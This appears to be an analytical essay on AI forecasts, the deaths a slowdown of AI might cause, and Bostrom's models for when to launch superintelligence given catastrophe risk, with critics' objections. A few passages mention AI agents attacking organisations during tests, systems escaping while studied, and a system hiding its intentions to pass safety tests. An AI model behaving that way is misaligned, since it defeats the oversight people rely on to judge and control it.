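The remaining dispute is largely about whether AI can do research without people. Kapoor and colleagues see a growing gap between tasks whose answers a computer can check, where AI has improved very fast, and open-ended tasks, where it has not. When they had AI agents write research papers, expert reviewers firmly rejected the papers. If agents start producing good papers, the argument from slow adoption will be much weaker, because research could accelerate even if only the organisations building AI adopted it.

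### The forecasts so far

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), the writer Benjamin Todd compared 18 months of forecasts about AI with what had happened. He found that the general public and superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events, had underestimated AI's progress the most. AI experts had also underestimated it, but by less. Only the heads of AI companies had mostly overestimated it, and only slightly.

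Some forecasts greatly underestimated AI progress. In August 2025, Todd, who was more bullish than most, predicted that AI would solve 32 per cent of FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard maths problems, by the end of 2026. AI had solved 94 per cent by September. In a December 2024 survey of more than a thousand AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the $1 million Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. OpenAI published an AI-written solution to one of these in September 2026.

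Forecasters did better on the economy, where most of them correctly expected AI to have little effect on employment and national income by now. Todd estimates that events have moved 70 to 90 per cent as fast as in *AI 2027*, so the AI Futures Project has predicted AI's capabilities well. Narayanan and Kapoor were also largely right about how slowly the rest of society would change. We can't infer from either success what will happen if AI takes over AI research.

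Todd's explanation of his own mistakes suggests that the problem was choosing which past data to use, rather than the outside view itself. AI began to improve faster in 2024, and a year later nobody could be sure whether this would last or whether progress would return to its old pace. He often guessed about halfway between the two. Both possibilities were based on past data, one on the previous year and the other on a longer period, so he faced the same problem as the insurer. His later forecasts also relied on past data, but they gave more weight to the recent trend and were more accurate.

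The scores should also count less against the experts' judgment than the number of wrong answers suggests. Results in mathematics, programming and company revenue all depend on how fast the same few models improve, so one surprise about the models could have made nearly every forecast wrong. The experts misjudged a single trend over 18 months, which is much weaker evidence against their judgment than a dozen unrelated errors would be.

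None of these forecasts was about danger. In a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute held in 2022, the median superforecaster put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at about 0.4 per cent, while the median AI expert put it at 3 per cent. Whether the lower figure should rise now that superforecasters have been so wrong about mathematics depends on their reasons for choosing it. A superforecaster who chose 0.4 per cent because she expected AI to remain weak for decades ought to raise it. Another may have expected powerful AI but thought people would notice and fix dangerous systems in time. What happened in July is better evidence about that than FrontierMath, which doesn't test it.

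## How many deaths would slower AI cause?

A two-year delay to advanced AI could cause about a million deaths or nearly 90 million, depending mostly on whether AI would improve medicine or end ageing. Both figures assume that a slowdown would hold back every medical use of AI. A slowdown that did not affect the tools chemists and doctors use could cause far fewer deaths.

### The claims

Andreessen made the bluntest claim in October 2023, writing that any slowing of AI will cost lives, though he doesn't estimate how many. His reasons are that medicine is in the stone age compared with what people and machines could achieve together, and that AI can fix "scores of common causes of death", from car crashes to pandemics to friendly fire. His claim is too broad, because slowing some uses of AI, such as writing advertisements, wouldn't cost lives. The day after Andreessen's piece appeared, Fortune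 (2023) asked whether anyone was seriously calling for slower AI in science and medicine.

Amodei's forecast is more detailed. In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he predicted that AI would compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10. He thought it could cut cancer deaths by 95 per cent or more, prevent Alzheimer's disease and double the human lifespan to about 150. The 5 to 10 years start only once "powerful AI" exists, which he defines as a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, running as millions of copies. He warned that he had used no rigorous method and would almost certainly be wrong about the details.

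He has since made both stronger and more cautious claims. In a video for investors that Anthropic released on 10 November 2026, he said that cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness would be "relics of the past" in less than a decade (Ramesh, 2026, *Anthropic CEO predicts AI could help cure major diseases within 10 years*). In the 2024 essay, he had promised only better treatment for heart disease and warned that existing damage from Alzheimer's might be very hard to reverse. Later in November, after the company's shares began trading, he was more careful. Open Magazine's *Can AI Deliver 100 Years of Medical Progress in 10?* quotes him as saying that "all we have are early results" and that trials will still take time. The share sale gave him an obvious reason to be hopeful, but it doesn't alone explain the main forecast, which he had made two years earlier.

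Neither man estimates how many deaths slower AI would cause. Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to about 62 million a year, the most that AI could prevent.

### The arithmetic

Suppose AI would eventually prevent *B* deaths a year, and we delay it by *D* years.

1. Draw a curve showing how many deaths AI prevents each year. It starts at zero when companies release the technology and rises to *B*.
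2. The delay moves the whole curve *D* years later.
3. The area between the old curve and the new one is the number of people who die because of the delay. It equals *D* × *B*, however slowly the curve rises.

For example, suppose AI would prevent 6.2 million deaths a year, but only after 20 years of steady progress. A two-year delay would then cause about 620,000 additional deaths in most years, and 12.4 million (2 × 6.2 million) over 22 years. The total would be the same if AI prevented 6.2 million deaths a year from the start, but the deaths would come sooner.

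The table applies this to three shares of the world's deaths. The six-week figure is how long Anthropic put off training its next model, though one company's delay causes deaths only if no rival would have done the same work in the meantime.

| Share of deaths prevented | Deaths prevented each year | Cost of a six-week delay | Cost of a two-year delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 620,000 | 70,000 | 1.2 million |
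| 10% | 6.2 million | 720,000 | 12.4 million |
| 70% | 43.4 million | 5 million | 87 million |

The 1 per cent share would mean that AI prevents about as many deaths as malaria causes, roughly 600,000 a year. Better screening and a few good drugs might achieve that. The 10 per cent share is like preventing two thirds of all cancer deaths worldwide. Chronic diseases such as heart disease, cancer and dementia cause about three quarters of deaths, mostly among older people, so AI would have to prevent nearly all of these to reach the 70 per cent share.

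It would be very hard to reach 70 per cent by curing one disease at a time, because an old person who survives cancer may soon die of a stroke. Demographers have estimated that ending cancer would add only about three years to average life expectancy in the United States. So the largest figure assumes that AI slows or reverses ageing. The people AI saves in the smaller figures will still die eventually, and those figures don't measure how much longer they live. A malaria vaccine may give a child another 60 years, and a new heart drug may give a man of 85 another two, but each counts as one death prevented.

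The formula also assumes that medicine without AI would not have found the same cures. Amodei notes that cancer death rates are already falling by about 2 per cent a year. If that continues, they will be about 18 per cent lower in ten years and 45 per cent lower in thirty, which leaves fewer deaths for AI to prevent. This makes little difference to the number of deaths a short delay would cause. It matters more for a permanent halt, because Amodei estimates that human scientists would make the same progress without AI in 50 to 100 years.

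Suppose companies could release an AI now, and the treatments it discovers would reach patients ten years later. Delaying the release by two years would lead to the deaths of people who would otherwise have been treated in the eleventh and twelfth years. Somebody who dies next year would die with or without the delay. The later deaths matter just as much, but people often mistakenly count the 170,000 people who will die today as victims of delay.

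### Finding a drug

Whether the right share is nearer 1 or 70 per cent depends on several steps, and AI has to do more than find molecules.

Amodei thinks biology is short of intelligence more than anything else. He estimates that about one major discovery a year, usually a new way to measure or alter living cells, accounts for more than half of all progress in the field. A small number of researchers make these discoveries, often later than they could have. For example, scientists had known since the 1980s about the bacterial immune system behind CRISPR, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. He concludes that with many more good researchers, human or artificial, such discoveries could come at least ten times as fast. He very much doubts that even those researchers could make a century of progress in one year, because cells take time to grow and many experiments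 depend on the results of earlier ones.

AI already speeds up the chemistry of drug discovery. The drug company Insilico Medicine reported that its projects took an average of 13 months to produce a molecule ready for the safety studies that come before human trials, compared with the usual two and a half to four years. AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind system, has given researchers predicted shapes for more than 200 million proteins.

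It is less clear that AI finds better drugs. A 2024 review of molecules discovered with AI found that 21 of 24 had passed the first phase of human trials, which mainly tests safety, well above the usual rate. But only 4 of 10 had passed the second phase, which tests whether a drug seems to work, and that is about average. Jeff Leiden, the executive chairman of Vertex Pharmaceuticals, called the idea that AI could cure 90 per cent of diseases within seven years "complete BS". According to Ramesh, Leiden said that about 50 AI companies were tested on a database of 10,000 compounds and none independently produced a working drug.

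Leiden's test is good evidence that AI cannot yet invent medicines unaided. It is less informative about Amodei's forecast, which concerns a system that could plan and direct nearly all of a biologist's work. Anthropic has six drug research partners and some programmes of its own, including work on muscular dystrophy, but most of its potential treatments have not reached human testing.

### Testing it on people

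One of the most interesting results so far is for rentosertib, a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a lung disease that often kills within a few years. Insilico used AI both to choose which protein to target and to design the molecule. In a 71-patient trial published in 2025, patients on the highest dose could breathe out an average of 98 millilitres more air after 12 weeks than at the start, while those on a placebo could breathe out 20 millilitres less. Both groups had fewer than 20 people, so a larger trial could easily show a smaller benefit or none. Zasocitinib, a psoriasis drug that chemists found partly through computer simulation and machine learning, has succeeded in two final-stage trials, but psoriasis rarely kills anyone, so the drug would prevent very few deaths.

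Amodei expects trials to get faster because AI will find drugs that work much better. He argues that many trials are slow because researchers have to detect a tiny benefit. The statistics support this, because the number of patients a trial needs falls with the square of the effect size. A trial that needs about 390 people in each group for a weak drug needs only about 25 for a drug four times as effective.

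But a trial that small would miss many side effects. If a drug seriously harms one patient in a hundred, there is a 78 per cent chance that none of the 25 people taking it will be harmed. A bigger effect also doesn't shorten the wait when a disease develops slowly. To prove that a pill taken at 50 prevents dementia at 75, researchers must wait 25 years or find an earlier sign that reliably predicts who will get it. Amodei accepts that drugs against ageing will need such signs, and nobody yet knows how well the signs will work.

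### Approval, factories and clinics

In a June 2026 essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei says drugs typically take seven to eight years to get through American or European testing and approval. If discovery takes three years and testing and approval take seven and a half, using AI to cut discovery to one year would reduce the total from ten and a half years to eight and a half. Demis Hassabis has suggested that AI could reduce the whole process to months or even weeks, but that would also require eliminating nearly all of the testing.

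Amodei fears that a flood of new drug candidates will "jam or overload" the regulators. He wants them to set standards now for accepting computer predictions of toxicity, simulated comparison groups and early signs of benefit. If regulators do become overloaded, delaying AI might cause fewer deaths than the formula implies, because plenty of drugs would still be waiting for trials. The delay would still cause some deaths if the delayed drugs were better than those already waiting and could have been tested ahead of them.

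Governments could also make these reforms during a pause. A reform that took two years off testing and approval would make up for a two-year delay in discovery. An accelerationist can fairly reply that patients would be better off with the reform and without the delay.

Patients then have to get the drug. Shortages limited the first Covid vaccinations, and in poor countries the wait can last much longer. Doctors had effective combinations of HIV drugs by 1996, but at the end of 2003 only about 2 per cent of the people in sub-Saharan Africa who needed them were taking them. Tuberculosis still kills more than a million people a year, although doctors have been able to cure it since the 1950s. Amodei says people generally use new medicines once they exist, but this is much truer of rich countries than of poor ones.

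Slow access to a cure does not reduce the deaths caused by discovering it later if every step after the discovery is delayed by the same amount. But sometimes the later steps don't depend on AI. If a clinic in rural Malawi will open in 2035 either way, a cure that is ready in 2031 will reach its patients as soon as one that is ready in 2029.

The share of deaths AI prevents can easily change because it is the product of all these steps. Suppose AI finds possible treatments for the diseases behind 60 per cent of deaths. Trials confirm half of the treatments, half of the world's patients get them, and they save two thirds of those patients. AI then prevents 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.67, or about 10 per cent, of deaths. If each of the four numbers were half as large, AI would prevent only about 0.6 per cent.

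Diagnosis avoids several of these steps, because a hospital can install a program without waiting for a new drug. In a Swedish trial of more than 100,000 women, radiologists who used AI to help read breast scans found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it, and had 44 per cent fewer scans to read. Cancers that the scan had missed later appeared in 1.55 per 1,000 women screened with AI and 1.76 per 1,000 screened without it, a difference that could be due to chance. It is still uncertain how many lives the earlier diagnoses will save.

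Bostrom concedes that AI systems just short of superintelligence are unlikely to reduce death rates quickly, because new treatments need long trials and then time to spread around the world. But his basic model makes the simplifying assumption that the death rate falls as soon as somebody successfully launches superintelligence. A superintelligence might find ways to shorten trials and build factories faster, but its first cures would still face many of the same obstacles. Anyone who died before those cures arrived would not benefit from an earlier launch.

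### What a slowdown would delay

The calculations so far cover a delay to all AI, but most proposals are narrower. According to Slashdot's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Calls For AI Slowdown* (2026), Amodei wants developers to slow "the pace at which we improve the capabilities" of their models. Under such a policy, Swedish radiologists could keep their screening program, and chemists could keep using AlphaFold, which cannot run a company or attack a computer network. Researchers could also use the extra time to find medical uses for the general models they already have.

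Amodei draws a similar distinction in his June essay. He wants governments to test the most powerful models and block dangerous ones, but with medicines that AI helps produce, he worries more that regulators will be too slow.

The main reply is that specialised tools may never produce the largest benefits. Amodei expects the breakthroughs to come from a "virtual biologist" that designs experiments and invents new methods, not from AI that only analyses data, and such a system would have to be general. Bostrom hopes that superintelligence will restore old people to youthful health. Even the mathematician Olle Haggstrom, whose *Full speed ahead!* calls accelerationism abhorrent in present circumstances, thinks the prospects for radical life extension would be excellent if people built a superintelligence that shared their aims.

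That agreement doesn't show that superintelligence is necessary. Amodei points out that existing drugs lengthen the maximum lifespan of rats by 25 to 50 per cent, though many treatments that work in rats fail in people. Bostrom allows that specialised AI, or ordinary medicine, could produce an effective treatment for ageing, and he thinks this is more plausible if superintelligence is decades away. His analysis supports waiting longer for safer AI if people could expect to live much longer anyway. But he doesn't estimate how likely such a treatment is, and the harm from delay depends heavily on that likelihood.

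To estimate how many deaths would result from delaying only general systems, we should subtract the deaths that specialised and existing systems would prevent anyway. Suppose those systems would prevent 4 per cent of deaths and more general ones would raise the share to 10 per cent. A two-year pause on the general systems would then lead to about 7.4 million deaths, compared with 12.4 million if it stopped the other systems too. If the general systems would raise the share to 70 per cent, the pause would still lead to about 82 million deaths. The subtraction therefore greatly lowers the estimate for somebody who expects better medicine, but barely changes it for somebody who expects superintelligence to end ageing.

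It may be hard to slow general AI models without affecting biological ones. Biologists use general models to write code and read papers, and a pause might frighten investors away from both kinds. But it might also free chips and engineers for medical work, and nobody has measured which effect would be larger. A cautious government might also hesitate to exempt every biological model, because some knowledge that helps design a vaccine could also help design a virus.

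### Deaths that AI would cause

An estimate that counts the deaths AI would prevent must also count the deaths it would cause. If AI would prevent *B* deaths a year and cause *H*, a delay of *D* years would cause a net *D* × (*B* − *H*) deaths. This excludes deaths from a catastrophe, which need a separate calculation.

Amodei warns in *The Adolescence of Technology* that terrorists could use powerful AI to do far more damage than they can now. Bostrom lists new biological weapons, swarms of armed drones and a major war among the dangers from systems just short of superintelligence. The World Health Organization estimates that the Covid pandemic caused about 15 million deaths in 2020 and 2021. If AI raised the chance of an engineered pandemic of that size by four percentage points a year, it would cause an average of 600,000 deaths a year. Those deaths would offset nearly all the lives saved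 if AI prevented 1 per cent of deaths, but only about a tenth of them if it prevented 10 per cent.

The four points are an invented figure, and the true effect could go the other way. Andreessen includes pandemics among the things AI could prevent, and faster vaccine design would help. The effect depends heavily on whether terrorists or vaccine makers get more out of the technology first. A delay may also prevent some harm rather than just postpone it. For example, if governments used the two years to make companies screen orders for dangerous DNA, the screening might prevent attacks long after the delay ended.

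Rushing AI can also delay cures if an accident provokes a backlash like those that followed thalidomide and Chernobyl. Suppose releasing AI two years earlier adds ten percentage points to the chance of an accident that leads governments to ban its medical use for 20 years. The added risk delays cures by two years on average, so patients gain nothing from the earlier release.

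## How much risk of catastrophe would be worth accepting for people now alive?

People now alive could have reason to accept a 97 per cent risk of catastrophe if they only wanted to live as long as possible, superintelligence would end ageing, and the only alternative was never building it. If they can wait for it to become safer, they should accept much less risk. In one of Bostrom's examples, the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to about 19 per cent. With more realistic death rates, that figure drops to about 9 per cent. Someone who also cares what happens to the world after her death should wait for an even lower risk.

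### Surgery or roulette

Bostrom compares developing advanced AI to heart surgery rather than Russian roulette because a heart patient is in danger even if she refuses the operation. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want a worldwide ban on advanced AI, called their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Bostrom replies that one could equally say "if nobody builds it, everyone dies", since most of us will die within a few decades anyway.

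The patient's decision depends on how fast her heart is failing, how quickly surgeons are improving, how good her life would be afterwards and how much risk she can bear. Bostrom assigns a number to each. Nobody has launched a superintelligence, so he tries starting risks from 1 to 99 per cent. He assumes that the launch happens on a single day and that a failed launch kills everyone at once, and he counts only people who already exist.

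### Now or never

In Bostrom's simplest model, people must launch superintelligence today or never. World life expectancy is about 73 and the median age is a little over 30, so he estimates that the average person would live another 40 years without superintelligence. He assumes that with it, everyone would be as healthy as a 20-year-old in a rich country. About 0.07 per cent of such people die each year, and someone who always faced that risk would live another 1,400 years on average.

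If the launch has a probability *x* of killing everyone, people can expect (1 − *x*) × 1,400 more years. That is more than 40 as long as

*x* < 1 − 40 ÷ 1,400 = 0.97

If superintelligence added only 20 years to the 40 that people could otherwise expect, the limit would be 1 − 40 ÷ 60, or 33 per cent. If life after the launch were also twice as good, the limit would be 66.7 per cent in this case and 98.6 per cent in the earlier one.

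In the online discussion of the paper, Bostrom said he had picked the figure of 1,400 somewhat arbitrarily, to counter the suggestion that a risky launch must shorten our lives. The calculation does counter it, but it relies on an average. One reader pointed out that the rich might keep the treatments for themselves. If only one person in ten got them, launching would still raise average life expectancy at any risk below 77 per cent, although nine people in ten would gain nothing.

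Few people want to delay superintelligence forever, so it is more useful to ask how long to wait than whether to build it at all. Bostrom notes that even Yudkowsky and Soares seem to favour building it eventually, after a very long delay.

### The timing rule

Suppose safety research steadily lowers the risk of a failed launch. Let *p* be the risk if we launched now and *s* the rate at which it falls. Let *m*₀ be the hazard of dying before the launch, which Bostrom sets at 1/40 a year, and *m*₁ the hazard after a successful launch, 1/1,400 a year. We can find the best time to launch by comparing a person's losses and gains from waiting slightly longer.

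1. While she waits, she may die of something else. This happens at the rate *m*₀ and robs her of (1 − *p*) ÷ *m*₁ expected years.
2. Meanwhile, the risk of a failed launch falls at the rate *s* × *p*, and avoiding a failed launch is worth 1 ÷ *m*₁ years to her.
3. She also gets to live through the waiting time itself, which is worth one year of life per year.
4. She should launch when the loss equals the gains, so that *m*₀(1 − *p*) ÷ *m*₁ = *sp* ÷ *m*₁ + 1.
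5. Multiplying by *m*₁ and rearranging gives *p* = (*m*₀ − *m*₁) ÷ (*s* + *m*₀).

If the risk falls by 10 per cent a year, *s* is −ln 0.9, or about 0.105, and the best time to launch is when the risk reaches 18.6 per cent. A risk that starts at 50 per cent takes 9.4 years to fall that far. At the start, she loses 17.5 expected years of life for each year of delay and gains about 75. After 9.4 years, the loss and the gain are both about 28.5.

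Bostrom reaches the same result by writing down how many years people can expect if the launch happens at time *t*, with a starting risk of *p*₀:

E(*t*) = (1 − e^(−*m*₀*t*)) ÷ *m*₀ + e^(−*m*₀*t*) × (1 − *p*₀e^(−*st*)) ÷ *m*₁

The first term is life before the launch and the second is life after it. Setting the slope to zero gives

*t* = (1 ÷ *s*) × ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *s*) ÷ (*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

Bostrom's own table also gives a wait of 9.4 years. If people launch at once, half of them survive. If they wait 9.4 years, 79 per cent live to see the launch and 81 per cent of those survive it, so 64 per cent survive overall. Waiting raises average remaining life from 700 years to about 910.

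The table gives the best wait for some of the other cases Bostrom tried.

| Yearly fall in risk | Starting risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No wait | No wait | No wait | No wait | No wait |
| 1% | No wait | No wait | No wait | 14.3 years | 31.4 years |
| 10% | No wait | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years |
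| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2 years |

Bostrom published a figure of 14.3 years for a 95 per cent risk that falls by 1 per cent a year. A reader who reprogrammed the model found that the figure should be 31.4 years, which matches the formula.

Long waits are best when the risk is high and research reduces it slowly but appreciably. If research is very fast, people soon have most of the benefit, and if it achieves almost nothing, they die waiting for very little improvement. This assumes that superintelligence would end ageing. If it only lengthened average remaining life from 40 years to 60, then by the same formula the best moment would come when the risk had fallen to about 6 per cent, which would take almost 20 years if it started at 50 per cent.

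### Impatience, better lives and risk aversion

So far, a year of life in the distant future has counted as much as next year. Many people care less about the distant future, so Bostrom discounts each year of life by 3 per cent for every year it lies ahead. A life expectancy of 1,400 years is then worth 33 of today's years, and one of 40 years is worth 18. He also considers that life after the launch might be better, and that people might dislike gambling with their lives.

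The table adds these changes one at a time. The waits are Bostrom's and assume a risk that starts at 50 per cent and falls by 10 per cent a year. He doesn't give the limits for launching now rather than never, but they follow from his formulas.

| Assumptions | Highest risk at which launching now beats never launching | Best wait | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic model | 97% | 9.4 years | 19% |
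| With 3% discounting | 44% | 11.3 years | 15% |
| And life after launch twice as good | 72% | 6.7 years | 25% |
| And moderate risk aversion | 61% | 8.4 years | 21% |

The 97 per cent acceptable risk assumes that a year of life a thousand years from now is worth as much as next year. If people discount future years even modestly, the figure falls by more than half. The best length of delay changes much less, because it depends mainly on how the rate of ordinary deaths compares with the pace of safety research.

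Impatience can favour a later or an earlier launch, depending on how much better life would be afterwards. If life would be no better than it is now, raising the discount rate from 1.5 to 5 per cent lengthens the best wait from 10.4 to 12.5 years. If life would be twice as good, the same change shortens the best wait from 7.7 to 5.7 years, because an impatient person dislikes putting off the improvement.

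The prospect of an even better life after the launch makes little difference to how long to wait. With 3 per cent discounting, the wait given by Bostrom's formula approaches about 3.6 years as the quality of that life rises without limit. A better life gives people more reason to want to live until the launch, but also more reason to want the launch to succeed.

Bostrom estimates risk aversion from studies of how people value longer lives. He points out that few people would toss a coin to decide whether they die at once or live twice as long. In his middle case, the value of a life rises with its discounted, quality-adjusted length raised to the power 0.74. Someone with those preferences would need about a 60 per cent chance of doubling that adjusted length to take the gamble. Real people may be far more cautious when everyone they know is also at risk.

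### Fast development, then a pause

Bostrom expects the risk to fall fastest just after engineers have built a system capable of superintelligence, because they can then study the system itself and use its help. In one scenario, the risk falls at 70 per cent a year for the first 0.3 years, at 25 per cent a year for the following year, at 10 per cent for five more years and at 2 per cent after that. The first 16 months would cut the risk almost in half, whereas 16 months of research before the system existed, at 10 per cent a year, would cut it by only about 13 per cent.

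He sums up the resulting strategy as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Suppose the system is five years away, launching it today would carry a 50 per cent risk, and research lowers that risk by 10 per cent a year in the meantime. If the date is fixed, the best plan in the model is to pause for 1.3 years once the system exists. If developers could have the system today, the best plan is to build it at once and pause for about four years, which would still mean launching it 11 months before the five-year date.

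This strategy depends on a burst of safety progress after engineers build the system, and nobody has measured that burst. If the risk fell equally fast before and after that point, there would be no advantage in having the system before the best launch date. Working with the real system should help, but AISI reports that the most advanced models are becoming harder to monitor, which is a reason to doubt that the burst will be so large.

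Bostrom also places all the danger at launch and treats a finished system in a laboratory as harmless. But the AI agents that attacked real organisations in 2026 did so during tests. If a system can escape while people are studying it, building it early adds years of danger that the model leaves out. Companies would also have to keep their competitors from launching first, and Bostrom admits the leader is only a few months ahead.

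The best length for the pause also depends on how many people die of ordinary causes during it. Suppose the system already exists, the starting risk is 50 per cent and research is somewhat slower than in the previous scenario. With a discount rate of 3 per cent, the best pause is 1.3 years. If medicine had already ended ageing, the best pause would be 6.3 years at the same rate, or almost 15 years at a rate of 1.5 per cent. Bostrom agrees with readers that better cryonics (preserving the dead at very low temperatures in the hope of reviving them) would also be a reason to wait longer.

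### What safety tests add

If the launch date is fixed, people cannot use what they learn before then to change it. In another model, Bostrom assumes that the decision-maker does not know how dangerous the system is. The decision-maker gives equal probability to seven levels of risk, from 1 to 99 per cent, and runs a test each time research has cut the risk by another fifth. A system with a 30 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe has a 30 per cent chance of failing the test.

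If the system already exists, her average estimate of the risk starts at 50 per cent and falls to 40 by the first test. Under Bayes' rule, the formula for revising an estimate with new evidence, a pass lowers it to about 24 per cent and a failure raises it to about 64. She launches early if the system keeps passing and waits if it keeps failing.

Tests can delay a launch and make it safer, but they can also lead to an earlier, riskier one. In one of Bostrom's scenarios, they lengthen the average wait from 3.9 years to about 5 and lower the average risk at launch from 23 to 21 per cent. In another, they shorten the wait from 6.3 years to 4.2 and raise the risk from 15 to 17 per cent, because people no longer delay systems that have done well. The decision-maker is better off by her own standards in both cases.

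The calculation assumes that dangerous systems fail tests more often than safe ones, which would not be true of a system that hid its intentions until launch. Bostrom adds that tests are useful only if the people in charge are willing to act on the results.

### How fast people really die

Bostrom's model greatly overstates how many people would die during a short delay. Its constant hazard of 1/40 means that 2.5 per cent of people die each year, but the actual figure is about 0.76 per cent, or about 62 million of the world's 8.2 billion people. People can still expect about 40 more years on average because most of them die late in life, not at a steady rate. During a wait of 9.4 years, 21 per cent of the people now alive would die in the model, compared with about 8 per cent at today's death rates for each age.

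The timing rule still works with a changing hazard if *m*₀ is the yearly death rate at launch among people alive today. That rate rises as they age, from 0.76 per cent now to about 1 per cent in ten years and 1.3 per cent in twenty. The table compares Bostrom's waits with those from a new calculation, which is not his and uses rough figures for world population and death rates by age. The risk again falls by 10 per cent a year.

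| Starting risk | Bostrom's best wait | Best wait with death rates by age | Risk at launch with death rates by age |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | No wait | No wait | 5% |
| 20% | 8 months | 9 years | 8% |
| 50% | 9.4 years | 16 years | 9% |
| 80% | 13.8 years | 19 years | 10% |

The correction matters most for people who think the risk is moderate. Someone who puts the starting risk at 20 per cent should wait nine years instead of eight months. It matters less in Bostrom's fuller models. With 3 per cent discounting and life twice as good after the launch, it lengthens the wait from 6.7 years to about 10 for a starting risk of 50 per cent. Even in the corrected model, waiting for near-certainty isn't justified, and launching at once is still best at a starting risk of 5 per cent.

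The new figures also leave out anyone born during the wait. By the sixteenth year, that would be roughly two billion people, all young and unlikely to die soon. A government that counted everyone alive at that point would have reason to wait a few more years.

### The old, the sick and the poor

An average also hides a conflict between generations, because humanity, unlike the heart patient, has no single state of health that could settle the launch date. Suppose the risk of a failed launch falls by 10 per cent a year and people care only about their own survival. Applied to one person at a time, the timing rule implies that a woman in her eighties with a 7 per cent chance of dying each year should want the launch once the risk is below about 40 per cent. A man of fifty with a 0.5 per cent yearly chance of dying should wait until the risk is about 4 per cent.

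Some philosophers think we should give extra weight to the interests of the worst off. Bostrom argues that this favours an earlier launch, since people who are sick, old or miserable have less to lose and cannot wait for better odds. He adds that people in poor countries, though younger on average, have somewhat fewer years left than people in rich ones.

The answer depends on who counts as badly off. An 85-year-old may have few years left, but she has already had many more than a child with the same illness. According to what Bostrom calls the "full cup" view, a person who reaches about 70 has had a full life and gains little from living much longer. If so, the potential benefit is smaller and the young have the most to lose, so the best launch date is considerably later.

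Bostrom rejects the full cup view because he thinks people confuse old age with the illness and loneliness that often come with it. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. The study is good evidence that very old people want to go on living, but much weaker evidence on whether someone's thousandth year would be worth as much as her eightieth.

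### What people want besides a longer life

Haggstrom objects that the paper mostly measures people's well-being and ignores what they want. He expects that ordinary people would find it absurd to be asked what chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 they would accept in return for living to 1,000, and he doesn't think they would say 95, 20 or even 1 per cent. He considers it unacceptable paternalism to risk their lives on the grounds that they misunderstand their own interests.

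People's first answers to such a strange question may be poor evidence. They are used to the idea of dying at about 80, and some of their reluctance to accept the risk could be status quo bias. But not all of the preferences Haggstrom has in mind are confused. A grandmother may sincerely prefer to die at 85 and leave her grandchildren safe, even if gambling with everyone's lives would give her a longer life on average.

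Bostrom argues that old people may want a later launch for the sake of their grandchildren, while young people may want an earlier one for the sake of their parents and grandparents, so the two effects roughly cancel out. This seems hasty, because a grandchild who wants to save her grandmother may still not want to risk her own children. The argument also leaves out future descendants and the survival of humanity as a whole.

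People disagree about how much the public cares about humanity's survival. In the discussion of the paper, one critic said that any politician would be horrified if everybody became infertile, even if those now alive lived happily until they died. Another reader cited a survey in which people who were asked about extinction in the plainest way did not regard it as uniquely bad, and he thought falling birth rates suggested the same. Bostrom replied that governments act more as if they were serving their present citizens than as if they gave equal weight to everyone who might ever live. He may be right, but a person can care about humanity's survival without giving future people equal weight.

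Bostrom's more general defence is that the person-affecting view is not his final position. He thinks it may be one part of a more complicated ethics, and that philosophers can learn something by examining it separately. Haggstrom accuses him of leaving himself a way out, since readers will remember the case for speed, and anyone who attacks it will hear that it was only an exercise. When a reader made a similar complaint, Bostrom conceded that people might well misuse the paper in this way. He does state the paper's limits, including that it does not by itself support any particular policy. But he also states without qualification that surgery is "the appropriate analogy", and readers will remember that longer than the limits.

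### Nobody signed the form

A heart patient gives informed consent to the risks of treatment, but most of humanity has not consented to the risks of transformative technology. Haggstrom thinks requiring everyone's consent would be too strict, because a single person could then block development. He proposes that developers at least have the support of a solid majority of the world's population, and he finds it shockingly elitist that Bostrom never mentions the issue.

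Another critic complained that the paper leaves the decision to a planner and not to the patient. Bostrom gave a partial answer, saying that the patient presumably makes the final choice and an analysis of the risks can help her make it. He also expects the decision about AI to come out of a process that is far from ideal, so people need to know in which direction to push. This is a fair defence of doing the calculation, but it does not give a company the right to act on it.

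Defenders of early launch can point out that nobody asks the dying to consent to a delay, which is one reason to include them in any vote. But we usually think that a surgeon needs permission to operate and does not need it to refrain, even when the patient will die without the operation. Anyone who rejects this distinction in the case of a launch has to explain why it should not apply to an action that affects eight billion people at once.

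### Dying alone and dying together

In a footnote, Bostrom says that his probability of catastrophe can also stand for the expected share of people whom the launch would kill. A reader pointed out that, in the simplest model, a launch certain to kill 97 per cent of people and let the rest live for 1,400 years is therefore exactly as good as a 97 per cent chance that everyone dies and a 3 per cent chance that everyone lives that long. Almost anyone would call the certain killing monstrous, so the reader asked why the gamble should be acceptable.

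Bostrom replied that he meant the model to show only that launching would raise life expectancy at any risk below 97 per cent, not that a risk that high is acceptable. His later models take other considerations into account. He also sees two possible differences between the cases. Killing people chosen by lot may be worse than letting technology advance, even if the outcomes are equally bad. The lottery also leaves some people with vastly longer lives than others, which is bad if equality matters in itself.

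These replies explain why the certain killing might be worse, but the reader's main point was that the gamble is worse in another way. The killing would leave 3 per cent of people, about 250 million, who could have children, remember the dead and rebuild, while losing the gamble would leave nobody to do so. The reader concluded that anyone who cares even slightly about this should prefer the killing that everybody finds monstrous to the gamble that Bostrom's formula allows. We can find this argument strong and still be unsure which is worse, since we could reasonably refuse both.

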